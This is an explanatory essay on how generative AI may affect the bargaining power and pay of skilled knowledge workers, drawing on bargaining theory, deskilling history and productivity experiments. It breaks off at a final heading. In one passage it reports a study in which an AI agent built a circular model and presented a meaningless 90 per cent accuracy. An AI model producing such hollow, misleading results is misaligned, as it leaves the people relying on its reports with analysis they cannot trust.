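# Generative AI and the Bargaining Power of Skilled Knowledge Workers

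## How pay is bargained, and what the argument about AI claims

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Much of what it produces is the kind of work done by knowledge workers, such as programmers, analysts, lawyers, translators and designers, who earn their living mainly by producing, judging or communicating information. Most public discussion of AI's effect on these workers is about whether they will keep their jobs. A smaller body of economic research examines what they will earn if they do, and in particular whether AI weakens their bargaining power, meaning their ability to secure a larger share of the value a job produces beyond what worker and employer could each get elsewhere.

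The worry is that if a firm gets nearly the same result whichever worker does a job, no one in that job can ask for much pay. Economists disagree about whether this is happening to skilled workers. Their disagreement is easier to understand once it is clear why these workers had anything to bargain over.

### Where the room for bargaining comes from

In the simplest textbook labour market, there is no bargaining over pay. Many employers compete for workers of identical ability, so a firm that pays slightly below the going rate loses all its staff, and a worker who asks for slightly more loses her place to someone just as good. Real employment differs from this, especially skilled employment. Few people may have the skill a job requires, and finding one of them takes months. An experienced employee also knows things that no applicant can know, such as why the firm built its software in a particular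 way, or which of a client's stated wishes the client actually means. Both sides would lose something by parting, so a range of wages leaves each of them better off than a separation would.

A worker's rent is any pay above the least they would accept to stay in the job. Employers earn rents too. In *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials and Rent Sharing in the U.S. Labor Market*, Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler (2019) set out to measure what American firms and their workers gain from ongoing employment relationships.

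Firms and workers often bargain over pay individually. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, surveyed 772 German firms and nearly 10,000 workers. They counted a firm as bargaining if it would pay different amounts to people in the same post whom it judged about equally productive. By that measure, 78 per cent of the firms' employees hold posts where individual bargaining is possible. About 95 per cent of firms bargain with managers and 85 per cent with experienced non-managers, but only 55 per cent with people entering the labour market. The scope for bargaining is modest. A typical firm can move a new entrant's pay by 3 per cent, an experienced non-manager's by 7 per cent and a manager's by 13 per cent.

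They also found that firms were most willing to adjust pay for posts they had trouble filling. Workers with better options elsewhere than their colleagues in the same occupation and workplace were also more likely to ask for an improvement and to get it. In many cases the worker turned down the rival offer and used it to improve her position with her current employer.

These figures show where bargaining is possible, but actual bargaining is less common. *Firms' Choices of Wage-Setting Protocols in the Presence of Minimum Wages* describes a survey by the economists Hall and Krueger of recent hires in the United States. About a third had bargained over pay when they were hired, and highly educated workers had done so more often. So the theory below fits knowledge workers better than it fits most employees, though it does not fit every knowledge worker.

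### The bargaining formula

Write p for the value of the job's output over some period, say a year. Write U for the worker's outside option, which is what she would get over the same period if this job ended, whether from another employer or from unemployment benefit. Write V for the employer's fallback: what the employer would get if she left, by hiring someone else or using a machine, once it has borne the cost of the change. The surplus is what the two of them create by staying together, over and above what they could get apart, or p − U − V. If the worker receives a fraction b of the surplus, her wage w is

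w = U + b(p − U − V).

The formula comes from Nash bargaining, a standard economic model named after the mathematician John Nash. The worker gains w − U from agreeing, and the employer gains p − w − V. The wage in this model maximizes the product (w − U)^b × (p − w − V)^(1−b). At that wage, b(p − w − V) = (1 − b)(w − U), and solving for w gives the formula above. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) derives a wage of the same form in the version of its theory where workers and firms bargain.

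In a job with p = 100, U = 60, V = 10 and b = 0.5, the surplus is 30. The worker gets her 60 plus half of the surplus, for a wage of 75, of which 15 is rent. The employer keeps 25, which is 15 more than the 10 it could have had without her. Any wage between 60 and 90 would leave both of them better off than parting.

In the same case, the labour share, the part of output value that goes to workers, is 75 per cent. The wage markdown is the gap between what a worker's output adds to revenue and the wage, divided by the wage. Here it is 25 divided by 75, or one third. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) defines the markdown this way because it then equals the rise in pay that would follow if employers lost all their wage-setting power, here from 75 to 100. Of the two measures, only the labour share is easy to observe for whole economies. The business news site Quartz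 reports official US figures in which labour's share of nonfarm business income fell from about 64 per cent to about 56 per cent over several decades. Most of that fall came before generative AI existed, so it is weak evidence about AI either way.

Economists often use "bargaining power" to mean b alone, but the argument about AI needs a looser sense. Suppose V rises from 10 to 20 because a replacement has become easier to find. The surplus shrinks to 20 and the wage falls to 70. The worker still gets half of the surplus, and her productivity and prospects elsewhere have not changed. But she receives a smaller share of what the job produces, and most people would say that her position has weakened.

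Many employers post a wage and don't negotiate. For them, the counterpart of bargaining power is monopsony power, an employer's ability to pay less without losing most of its staff. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) defines it through the firm-level elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in a firm's workforce when it alone changes its wage by one per cent. At an elasticity of 2, a firm that cut wages by 10 per cent would lose about 20 per cent of its workers. Most estimates lie between 1 and 4, with a median of around 2. In the basic theory, a profit-maximizing firm sets a markdown of one divided by this elasticity, so an employer would post the wage of 75 in the example if it faced an elasticity of 3, which is within the range of most estimates.

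Monopsony research has mostly been about the worker's alternatives, while the argument about AI is mainly about the employer's alternatives.

### What it costs to lose someone

V is hard to observe. A firm's accounts do not record what an employee's absence would have cost, and resignations are a poor guide, since people may leave because the firm is already in trouble. Economists have therefore studied what happens to firms when employees die.

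Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to compare roughly 34,000 firms with fewer than 30 employees, in each of which a worker had died unexpectedly, with similar firms that had no death. They excluded deaths of workers who had been in hospital or off sick for a long spell in the previous five years. After a death, the remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 per cent in the following year, and they became more likely to stay. In a frictionless market, the firm would have hired a replacement and nothing would have changed for them. Over five years, their combined gains came to about €4,241, or 13 per cent of the dead colleague's annual earnings. The gains went mostly to people in the same occupation as the deceased, and were larger where few outsiders in the area did that kind of work.

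The firm probably could not easily hire someone with the missing skill, and so paid more to keep the people who still had it. If the extra pay had been compensation for a sadder or more frightening workplace, more of the remaining workers should have left. By fitting a model to these responses, Jäger and colleagues estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of annual salary. The low figure allows for the chance that some of the extra earnings reflect longer hours. Surveys of recruitment and training costs usually give a figure nearer one month's pay. The higher estimates depend on the model being roughly right, but even at 65 per cent of salary, replacing a worker is a poor fallback for an employer.

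This shows that firms pay to avoid further losses when skill is hard to replace. *Which Workers Earn More at Productive Firms?* (Bloesch, Larsen and Taska, 2022) examines whether hard-to-replace workers generally earn more. It gives the example of a restaurant with one cook and one waiter, which can sell nothing if either is missing. A new cook must spend time learning the recipes, while a new waiter can start almost at once. If the restaurant becomes fashionable, the owner has reason to raise the cook's pay, because losing the cook suddenly would now cost more. The waiter still earns the market rate. Economists call the cook's advantage hold-up power.

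They found the same pattern in Danish data. In each of the three years after a manager died, the firm's value added minus its wage bill fell by nearly the manager's annual pay. Losses were moderate after the deaths of professionals and technicians, and smallest after those of administrative, service and manual workers. When a firm's productivity rose lastingly by 10 per cent, wages rose in a similar order, by about 1.4 per cent for managers, 0.6 per cent for professionals and technicians, and a little under 0.5 per cent for administrative, service and manual workers.

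The difference between those last two groups is well within the margin of error, which matters because most knowledge workers are professionals or technicians rather than managers. On this evidence, the typical analyst or programmer has some hold-up power, though much less than her manager. That power seems to come from being hard to replace rather than from schooling. Once Bloesch and colleagues accounted for how much a job's tasks differed from those of other jobs in the same firm, workers in more educated occupations gained no more from their employer's success than workers in less educated ones.

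### The argument in four premises

The argument about generative AI is that if pay depends partly on how hard a worker is to replace, a technology that made skilled people easier to replace could lower their pay.

1. AI makes the quality of output depend less on who produces it.
2. Employers then treat workers as interchangeable.
3. This improves the employer's fallback more than it improves the worker's outside option.
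4. Employers use the advantage to hold pay down.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026) link the first two steps in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, a study of hiring on the freelance platform Upwork: AI narrows the differences in output between people, and employers come to see workers of unequal skill and experience as closer substitutes. The remaining steps come mainly from Fukui and colleagues. In their model, firms standardize tasks so that a worker's own know-how matters less, which lets the firms fill vacancies easily and pay less to do so. The researchers' examples come largely from fast food, warehouses and call centres. The argument about generative AI goes a step further by applying this reasoning to lawyers and software engineers.

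None of the steps in this argument follows automatically. Suppose two lawyers of very different ability now draft equally good contracts with the help of AI. Their employer may still care which of them stays, because one has worked with the client for six years. People are costly to replace partly because of what they know about a particular firm, and a tool that evens out drafting doesn't change that unless it also captures what the experienced lawyer knows.

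If her employer can easily find interchangeable workers, a rival employer may also find it easier to take her on. If U and V both rise by 10 in the example, to 70 and 20, the surplus falls to 10 and the wage is 70 plus 5, which is still 75. With b at one half, the wage falls only if V rises by more than U. When the worker's share of the surplus is smaller, V must rise by even more, because her pay then depends more on her outside option. At b = 0.3, V would have to rise more than twice as much as U.

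"Hold pay down" is also ambiguous, because AI may raise the value of what she produces, so that her wage rises while her share of that value falls. If p goes from 100 to 120 while V goes from 10 to 20, her wage rises from 75 to 80 and the labour share drops from 75 per cent to 67. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School gave Quartz an example from law firms. A junior associate who could once demand 20 per cent of her billable hours now bills more but takes 10 per cent, since the firm can answer any larger demand by pointing to AI. Her income rises only if her billings more than double. Keum's figures are illustrative, not measured, and the firm's fallback in his example is AI itself, whereas the four premises are mainly about other workers.

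Finally, an employer may have the power to hold down pay and not use it. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu therefore distinguish monopsony power from the markdown, which is the gap between what workers add to revenue and what they are paid. A minimum wage can force a powerful employer to pay workers everything they add to revenue, and a firm may choose to pay more because people work less hard, or feel cheated, when it pays them little. Minimum wages rarely affect lawyers' pay, but a firm's concern about effort and resentment might.

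### Why this is not a claim about job loss

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The four premises could all be true even if he is wrong, because in the formula pay can fall without job losses. The worker and her employer stay together as long as the surplus is positive, which in the example means as long as V is below 40. As V rises from 10 towards 40, her wage falls from 75 towards 60, the level of her outside option. She keeps her job throughout, so the fall in her wage would not appear in employment statistics.

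Above 40, the employer and the worker part ways, and the effect on employment depends on the employer's fallback. If the fallback is another person, that person takes the job and total employment is unchanged. If it is a machine, the job disappears. This second case is automation, in which a machine takes over a task from a worker. Standardization, in which the worker still does the task but her own know-how matters less to the result, need not eliminate any jobs. Fukui and colleagues model it as a change in which people continue to perform every task.

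The two can occur together, and a firm may use the prospect of automation to bargain harder without automating. But they show up differently in the data. For instance, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found that pay in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to pay in less exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment.

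## The older argument that simplified work weakens workers

The idea that simpler work weakens workers' position dates from the first factories, and by the 1970s sociologists were applying it to computer programmers.

### Dividing the work

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop. He estimated that a man making pins alone might finish 20 in a day, while ten men who divided about eighteen operations among themselves made about 4,800 each. Smith thought they gained speed through practice, lost no time switching tasks, and were more likely to invent machines for an operation they did all day. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith and J.B. Say on the Division of Labour* summarizes a 1763 passage in which he argued that divided labour allowed both higher wages and cheaper pins.

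The English mathematician Charles Babbage argued in *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that Smith had missed the most important reason dividing work makes goods cheaper. If one person makes the whole pin, the employer needs someone skilled enough for the hardest step and pays that person's rate for the easy steps too. Dividing the work lets the employer buy only the skill each step needs.

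Babbage worked out the labor cost of making a pound of pins, about 5,500 of them. The man who tinned the pins earned six shillings a day, and the women who fixed the heads earned about a fifth of that.

| Step | Hours | Cost with divided labour (pence) | Cost if the tinner did it (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the heads | 4.00 | 5.00 | 24.00 |
| Sticking pins into paper | 2.13 | 3.20 | 12.79 |
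| All other steps | 1.56 | 4.68 | 9.35 |
| Whole pound | 7.69 | 12.87 | 46.14 |

The pins would cost about 3.6 times as much to make if the tinner did every step. Babbage assumed that the tinner would work just as fast as the specialists, so the saving comes entirely from paying lower rates for the easy steps, not from the gains in speed that Smith described.

Babbage also considered how this affected workers' terms. A boy who learns only one step becomes useful to his master sooner, and if masters compete for apprentices he can ask for a better deal. But because the step is easy to learn, more parents will have their children trained in it, and wages "will soon fall". Babbage's 1832 paragraph contains both sides of the modern dispute. When workers can learn a job quickly, they can move more easily, which raises their outside option U, and employers can replace them more easily, which raises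 the fallback V. Babbage expected the second effect to be stronger, but he gave no wage figures to support this.

Babbage was also sure that employers could divide mental work in the same way. In the 1790s the French government had asked Gaspard de Prony to produce an enormous set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. De Prony found Smith's chapter on pins in a bookshop and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight competent calculators turned these into starting numbers and checked the results. Between sixty and eighty other people did nothing but add and subtract. Nine tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who did.

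Babbage explained the method with a table of squares. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and these differences rise by 2 each time. Anyone given the numbers 1, 3 and 2 can therefore extend the table by addition alone. This standardized knowledge work. People still did every sum, but the quality of the tables no longer depended on how much mathematics they knew. Babbage expected automation to follow, and was developing a calculating engine that would replace the sixty to eighty people who did the adding.

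In *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849), Karl Marx argued that dividing work made a worker's special skill worthless and left him with labour "that anyone can perform" (in the translation that Fukui and colleagues quote at the start of their 2026 paper on commoditization). He reasoned that more workers would then compete for the job and that, because it took little training, the wage would no longer have to cover the cost of training.

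Marx did not think that real wages had to fall. In one of his examples, the daily wage falls from three shillings to two while prices fall by two thirds. The worker can buy twice as much, yet the employer keeps an extra shilling. Marx called the worker's share of the new value the relative wage, which is close to what economists now call the labour share.

### Taking over craft knowledge

Babbage's employer already knew the steps, but in many trades only the workers did. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) described factories where men in twenty or thirty trades held a mass of traditional knowledge that their managers mostly lacked. He called this knowledge every tradesman's principal asset. He wanted managers to collect it, reduce it to rules, and give each man written instructions for the day.

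Taylor's best-known case is the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company. Each man had been loading about 12½ tons a day for $1.15. Taylor picked one man and had a supervisor tell him exactly when to lift and when to rest, and the man loaded about 47 tons a day for $1.85. His output nearly quadrupled while his pay rose by about 60 per cent, so the labour cost per ton fell from about 9 cents to 4. This account comes from Taylor himself, who was promoting his method. He admitted that only about one man in eight could keep up the pace.

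Machinists are closer to today's knowledge workers. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which made "deskilling" a subject of academic research, describes what Taylor did to their trade. A machinist using a lathe had to weigh a dozen variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the depth and speed of the cut. Taylor ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over 26 years and put the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on it rather than their own judgement.

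Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, and argued that employers would later divide mental work in the same way. He thought they did this mainly to make labour cheaper. He also noted that employers cut Taylor's bonuses whenever labour market conditions allowed, which left men working at the new pace for little more than the going rate. So in Braverman's account, too, how much of the bonus workers kept depended partly on what other employers would pay.

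The economist Stephen Marglin gave a different explanation in an article published the same year, and *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour?* (Tinel, 2013) sets out his reasoning. Marglin thought that workers could get most of Smith's gains without specializing for life, since a pin-maker who spends several days on one step before moving to the next loses hardly any time in switching. He concluded that employers kept each worker to one step so that nobody could make a saleable product alone. One of his examples was a friend who learned sandal-making from a master who taught him everything except how to buy leather. Marglin's employer gains by keeping the worker's outside option low, whereas Babbage's gains by improving his own fallback.

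Tinel objects that Marglin has the history backwards. The craftsmen the first capitalists employed still knew their whole trade, so ignorance cannot explain why they accepted a boss. They probably had no other way to make a living. The sandal story fits this reading quite well, because Marglin says his friend could have learned to buy leather by trial and error if he had had about $1,000 to lose.

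### The forecast about programmers

Employers in the 1960s had good reason to want programming to depend less on programmers. Ensmenger and Aspray, in *Software as Labor Process*, report that competition for staff had probably made programming the best-paid technical occupation in the United States, and that an early IBM study found the best programmers ten times as efficient as average ones. They argue that several of the main innovations in programming reflected employers' worries about finding, training and managing these people. New programming languages were among these innovations. An IBM advertisement for the language PL/I, described in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013), featured "Susie Meyer", who could use it for both scientific and commercial work despite having no programming experience. The new languages were also supposed to help expert programmers with harder problems.

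The sociologist Philip Kraft argued in *Programmers and Managers* (1977) that managers were doing to programmers what Taylor had done to machinists. His main evidence was structured programming, a method of writing programs using a few standard control structures. He expected it to let firms replace experienced programmers with cheaper, younger ones.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1978) rejected this argument entirely in *A book review*. He had helped create structured programming, so he was hardly neutral, but he had a serious point. He argued that machines could take over the clerical part of programming but the non-routine part would remain. Because people were also asking computers to do more ambitious things, he wrote, the profession as a whole needed more intellectual skill than before. He also complained that Kraft offered almost no evidence, though his own evidence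 that managers did not behave as Kraft described was that he had never met one who would.

Nearly three decades later, *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, a column in Communications of the ACM, compared the forecasts of Kraft and another critic, Joan Greenbaum, with what had happened. Structured programming had given way to other methods that nobody accused of deskilling. Software had become more complex, and maintaining it was as hard to manage as ever. Kraft may have been right about what some managers wanted, since the shortage gave them a motive, but he was wrong about the result, at least for the rest of the century. The column appeared long before machines could write whole programs from a description, so it cannot show what happens when they do.

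### What happened to skill and pay

Kraft's forecast failed partly because new skilled work appeared as old skills lost their value. Marx had noted this exception, in which dividing the work created new and more comprehensive functions. Historians have tried to count how often it applies.

Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo, in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (2014), used American census records of occupations from 1850 to the early twentieth century. They sorted jobs into white-collar work, skilled manual work such as that of artisans, and the less skilled work of machine operatives and labourers. Within manufacturing, the artisans' share of jobs fell while the shares of the other two groups grew. In the economy as a whole, the share of less skilled jobs fell, the share of skilled manual jobs held steady and the share of white-collar jobs grew. Deskilling therefore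 happened to artisans, but it describes the whole labour market poorly. Occupational titles are also a crude measure of skill, because they can't show whether a clerk in 1910 needed less know-how than a clerk in 1850.

Workers also resisted. At the Midvale Steel Works, where Taylor first became a gang boss, the machinists held output to about a third of what he thought possible. When he replaced one of them, the new man joined the others, and the fight lasted two or three years. Kraft, by contrast, was astonished at how readily programmers accepted their managers' view of the changes.

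Managers also don't always want to control how work is done. Taylor complained that the best managers of his day let workers choose their own methods and offered them incentives for effort. The economist Andrew Friedman later used the term "responsible autonomy" for a modern version of this, in which firms give valued staff freedom in return for loyalty. It makes most sense where managers can't easily tell good work from bad, as is often true with professionals.

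The hardest evidence for Braverman's followers to explain came from pay. In the United States, the gap between the wages of university graduates and those of people who had only finished high school narrowed in the 1970s. It then widened for about three decades, and by 2008 the average graduate earned nearly twice as much a week. The usual explanation is skill-biased technical change, meaning technology that raises employers' demand for educated workers more than for others. Katz and Kevin Murphy, in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963–1987* (1992), fitted the premium with the equation

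ln(wage of graduates / wage of high-school workers) = constant + 0.033 × year − 0.709 × ln(supply of graduates / supply of high-school workers).

When the relative supply of graduates rose by 10 per cent, their relative pay fell by about 7 per cent. With supply held fixed, their pay premium grew by about 3 per cent a year. The premium fell in the 1970s, when many graduates entered the labour market, and rose later, when their numbers grew more slowly.

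The 3 per cent is whatever supply leaves unexplained, so linking it to computers requires other evidence. Alan Krueger found in 1993 that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than similar people who did not. But John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar advantage in Germany for people who used pencils, which suggests that computers had gone to workers who were already better paid. More convincingly, a 1998 study by David Autor, Katz and Krueger found that industries that adopted computers more heavily also shifted faster towards educated workers.

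This record is strong evidence against the prediction that technology would cheapen educated labour in general. It is weaker evidence about bargaining power, because the premium measures graduates' pay relative to other workers' pay, and it could rise while graduates received a shrinking share of what they produced.

### What carries over to text, code and analysis

Babbage's principle applies directly to generative AI. If AI lets a paralegal draft a contract that once needed a lawyer, the firm can pay a lawyer only for the clauses that still need one. De Prony's adders show that mental work can be divided in this way too.

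Marglin's version applies less well to generative AI, which does not have to divide a job into pieces. A programmer who once relied on a designer and a tester may now build a whole product, and someone in the position of Marglin's friend could now ask a chatbot about leather. Such workers depend less on an employer to put the pieces together, so their outside option may improve.

Standardizing work also takes less time and capital than it once did. Taylor needed 26 years to standardize machinists' work, and Babbage thought dividing labour required large amounts of capital and high demand for the product. A small firm can now rent a system that works across many occupations. Its rivals can too, and Marx expected such competition to make employers pass their savings on to customers through lower prices.

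The ease of checking work is the part of the older argument that carries over least. De Prony had two workshops do the same sums separately and compared the answers. Programmers can do something similar by running tests, but two legal opinions can differ without either being wrong. Babbage observed that a buyer's real cost includes the trouble of judging the goods. Grocers made almost nothing on loaf sugar because anyone could judge it at a glance, while tea was very hard to judge. A client who cannot tell a sound opinion from one that merely reads well still has reason to pay a lawyer she trusts.

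## Whether generative AI makes workers' output more alike

The first premise is that AI makes the quality of output depend less on who produces it. Researchers have mostly tested it by giving an AI tool to some workers and not others, then checking whether weaker workers gain more than stronger ones. If the gap in output narrows as a result, economists call this performance compression.

The best-known of these experiments used AI models from 2020 to 2023, which were far weaker than today's and mostly suggested text or code for a person to use. Nearly all of these experiments found that AI narrowed the gaps in performance between workers on tasks it could do well. There is less evidence on newer AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves, and the results are more mixed.

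### The early experiments

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Half of them could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for the second task. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Participants with access took about 16 minutes, compared with 27 for those without, and their grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher.

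In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades. In the group with ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.14. In that group, people with low first grades gained one or two points, people with high first grades kept them, and both worked faster.

Most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. This experiment therefore comes close to automation, and an employer might conclude that the writer was unnecessary rather than replaceable by another writer. Noy and Zhang also note that their tasks suited ChatGPT because they required clear, generic prose and no knowledge of a particular company.

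The early evidence from programming is weaker. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers in mid-2022 to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types, took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for the others. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, but that estimate fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Programmers who coded for more hours a day also gained more, which doesn't fit the idea that AI simply levels workers' performance. The researchers did not study code quality beyond twelve automatic tests, and three of the four worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

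Later trials found smaller gains. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that a field experiment in three organizations found roughly half the earlier speed-up, and that less experienced developers again gained the most. *How much does AI impact development speed* (2024) describes a company trial in which developers with AI were about 21 per cent faster. Those who coded more seemed to gain more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

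Consultants are among the more skilled knowledge workers. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 realistic tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants given the model completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced better answers. Answers improved by about 43 per cent for those who had started in the bottom half and 17 per cent for those in the top half, according to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026).

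The evidence from customer support is stronger because it comes from people doing their ordinary jobs over many months. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. In late 2020 and early 2021, their employer began introducing an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies. Its developer had trained it on past conversations and given extra weight to those of the best agents. Managers decided when each agent got the assistant, so access was not random, although a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

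Customer service agents with the AI assistant resolved about 15 per cent more issues per hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 per cent more, while the most skilled fifth had no significant change in speed and slightly lower resolution rates and customer satisfaction. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The wording of strong and weak agents also became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61, a noticeable change given that a strong agent's own writing before and after the assistant arrived scored only 0.67. This evidence is suggestive, because changes in customers' questions could also have affected the wording.

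Some of the levelling happened because agents learned from the assistant. When it broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished conversations faster than they had before it arrived. An agent who has learned the best agents' methods can take them to another employer, which raises her own outside option U as well as the employer's fallback V.

The researchers had no pay records. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's pay and thought AI might have raised those bonuses. They also said that firms commonly raise bonus targets when too many agents reach them.

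### How the average can rise while the gap shrinks

Suppose two consultants would earn grades of 4 and 6 without AI, and AI improves their work by the percentages from the consulting experiment.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker consultant (gains 43 per cent) | 4.00 | 5.72 |
| Stronger consultant (gains 17 per cent) | 6.00 | 7.02 |
| Average | 5.00 | 6.37 |
| Gap | 2.00 | 1.30 |

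Both consultants do better work than before. But the employer's fallback has also improved, because if the stronger consultant left and the weaker one took over, the firm would now lose 1.30 points of quality instead of 2.

A finding that novices gained more in percentage terms does not by itself show that the gap narrowed. If the weaker worker in this example had gained only 20 per cent, the grades would be 4.80 and 7.02, and the gap would have grown to 2.22. He has to gain more than 25.5 per cent for the gap to shrink. The gap did narrow in the customer-support study, because the weakest fifth gained about half a resolved issue per hour while the strongest gained nothing detectable.

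AI also usually narrows the gaps between workers without closing them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* reports an experiment in which AI greatly reduced the difference in performance between more and less educated participants, but the more educated still did better on average.

The gap can also shrink because the best workers' performance falls. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomized trial in early 2024 at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, with 5,940 customer service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. Half of them received AI suggestions that they could send with one click. On a five-point scale, access raised customers' ratings of the worst-rated fifth of agents by 0.81 points and lowered those of the best-rated fifth by 0.28, which left the best agents ahead by a much smaller margin.

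Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines. Agents handled several conversations at once, and those in the top fifth who used the assistant spent more time away from each customer and replied more slowly. Customers' ratings of different agents became more alike than the agents' results did. Access to the assistant had no detectable effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, except that the top fifth's customers came back slightly more often. Alibaba's rules fixed which solutions agents could offer, and the assistant changed only how quickly and pleasantly they offered them.

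### When the tool is wrong

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave their consultants one task chosen because it was beyond GPT-4. According to Wong's *The Skill Content of AI* (2026), the task combined an interview with an executive and the company's internal data. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without. The task looked about as hard as the others, and the consultants could not easily tell that GPT-4 would fail at it.

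This result shows that AI made the consultants worse as a group, not that the gap between them widened, and newer models may handle that task well. But the result does show that levelling depends on the tool being right or on someone noticing when it is wrong, and people may differ a good deal in how well they notice.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) suggests why AI narrows the gaps between workers in some studies and widens them in others. In the studies where gaps narrowed, the tool either supplied expertise that weaker workers lacked or produced reliably good output. Inexperienced online sales agents, for instance, gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. In the studies where AI widened gaps or did harm, users had to decide for themselves which of its output to accept. In one of these, AI gave open-ended business advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya.

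The second half of this explanation seems incomplete. The support agents that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied could also reject any suggestion, and on average they followed only 38 per cent. Perhaps the effect depends on how easily a user can judge the advice. A support agent can read a suggested reply in seconds and see how the customer reacts, while an entrepreneur may wait months to learn whether a new price was a mistake.

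Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, put the two cases into one formula:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u.

Here S is the worker's skill and u, between 0 and 1, is how intensively she uses AI. The tool adds α regardless of who uses it, and β is how much its contribution grows with the user's skill. The term γ reflects that people hand over their easiest tasks first. If two workers use AI equally, the α and γ terms are the same for both, so the gap in their output is the gap in their skill multiplied by 1 + (β − 1)u.

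If two workers' skills differ by 10 and u is 0.5, the gap in their output falls to 7 when β is 0.4 and rises to 13 when β is 1.6. Caosun and Aral stress that β depends on how people use the software, so it can vary within a firm even when everyone uses the same model. They expect β to be low for reports written from a template, where a senior partner gets little more from the tool than a first-year associate, and high for advice on a client's strategy.

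Their model also allows skill to change. People who hand work to AI get less practice, and when the tool's value depends little on expertise, novices can lose their skill entirely while experienced workers reach their full potential. Workers' output could then look more alike for a while even as the gap in their skills widened. The customer-support agents, by contrast, kept some of their improvement when the assistant failed, but they were reading and choosing among suggestions rather than handing over the whole job.

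### Experts and novices working with agents

People who work with agents spend less time producing and more time describing tasks and checking results. Experience may matter more for this than for typing code. Caosun and Aral cite a 2026 study by Sarkar in which experienced developers accepted more of what agents produced, whereas less experienced developers accepted more from autocompletion, which finishes a line of code as the user types. Experienced developers may give agents better instructions, or they may trust them more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites research in which the ability to evaluate, debug and check AI code remained concentrated among experienced developers, and access to AI widened that gap.

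Becker and colleagues found that experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The study tested tools from early 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably out of date. Developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them, since that error concerns people rather than software.

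In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company who had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a firm, all using the same agent. The data did not record who had left. Without human guidance, the agent invented a label for leaving from certain variables and then used the same variables to predict it, so its accuracy of about 90 per cent was meaningless.

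Six of the twelve novices produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. But novices understood their work less, scoring 22 per cent on questions about it, compared with 51 per cent for experts. Two experts noticed that the model was circular, but no novices did. Other experts did no better than novices, and three of the eight scored zero on understanding, including one who had handed the whole job to the agent and run out of time to review it.

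The experts' finished work was only slightly more valid than the novices', at 59 per cent against 50 on the researchers' scale, and with 20 people the difference could easily be due to chance. An employer who looked only at the notebooks would probably have preferred the novices'. The time limit may also have favoured the novices, because the company had given job applicants several days for this task. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI narrows the gap between experts and novices when time is short and helps experts more when it isn't.

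*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) cites a model in which, as AI improves, its benefits first become more equal, because it makes up for differences in raw skill, and then less equal, because judgement becomes the main thing people contribute. The early experiments fit the first stage, but the agent studies are still too few and too small to show whether the second stage occurs.

### From a first draft to finished work

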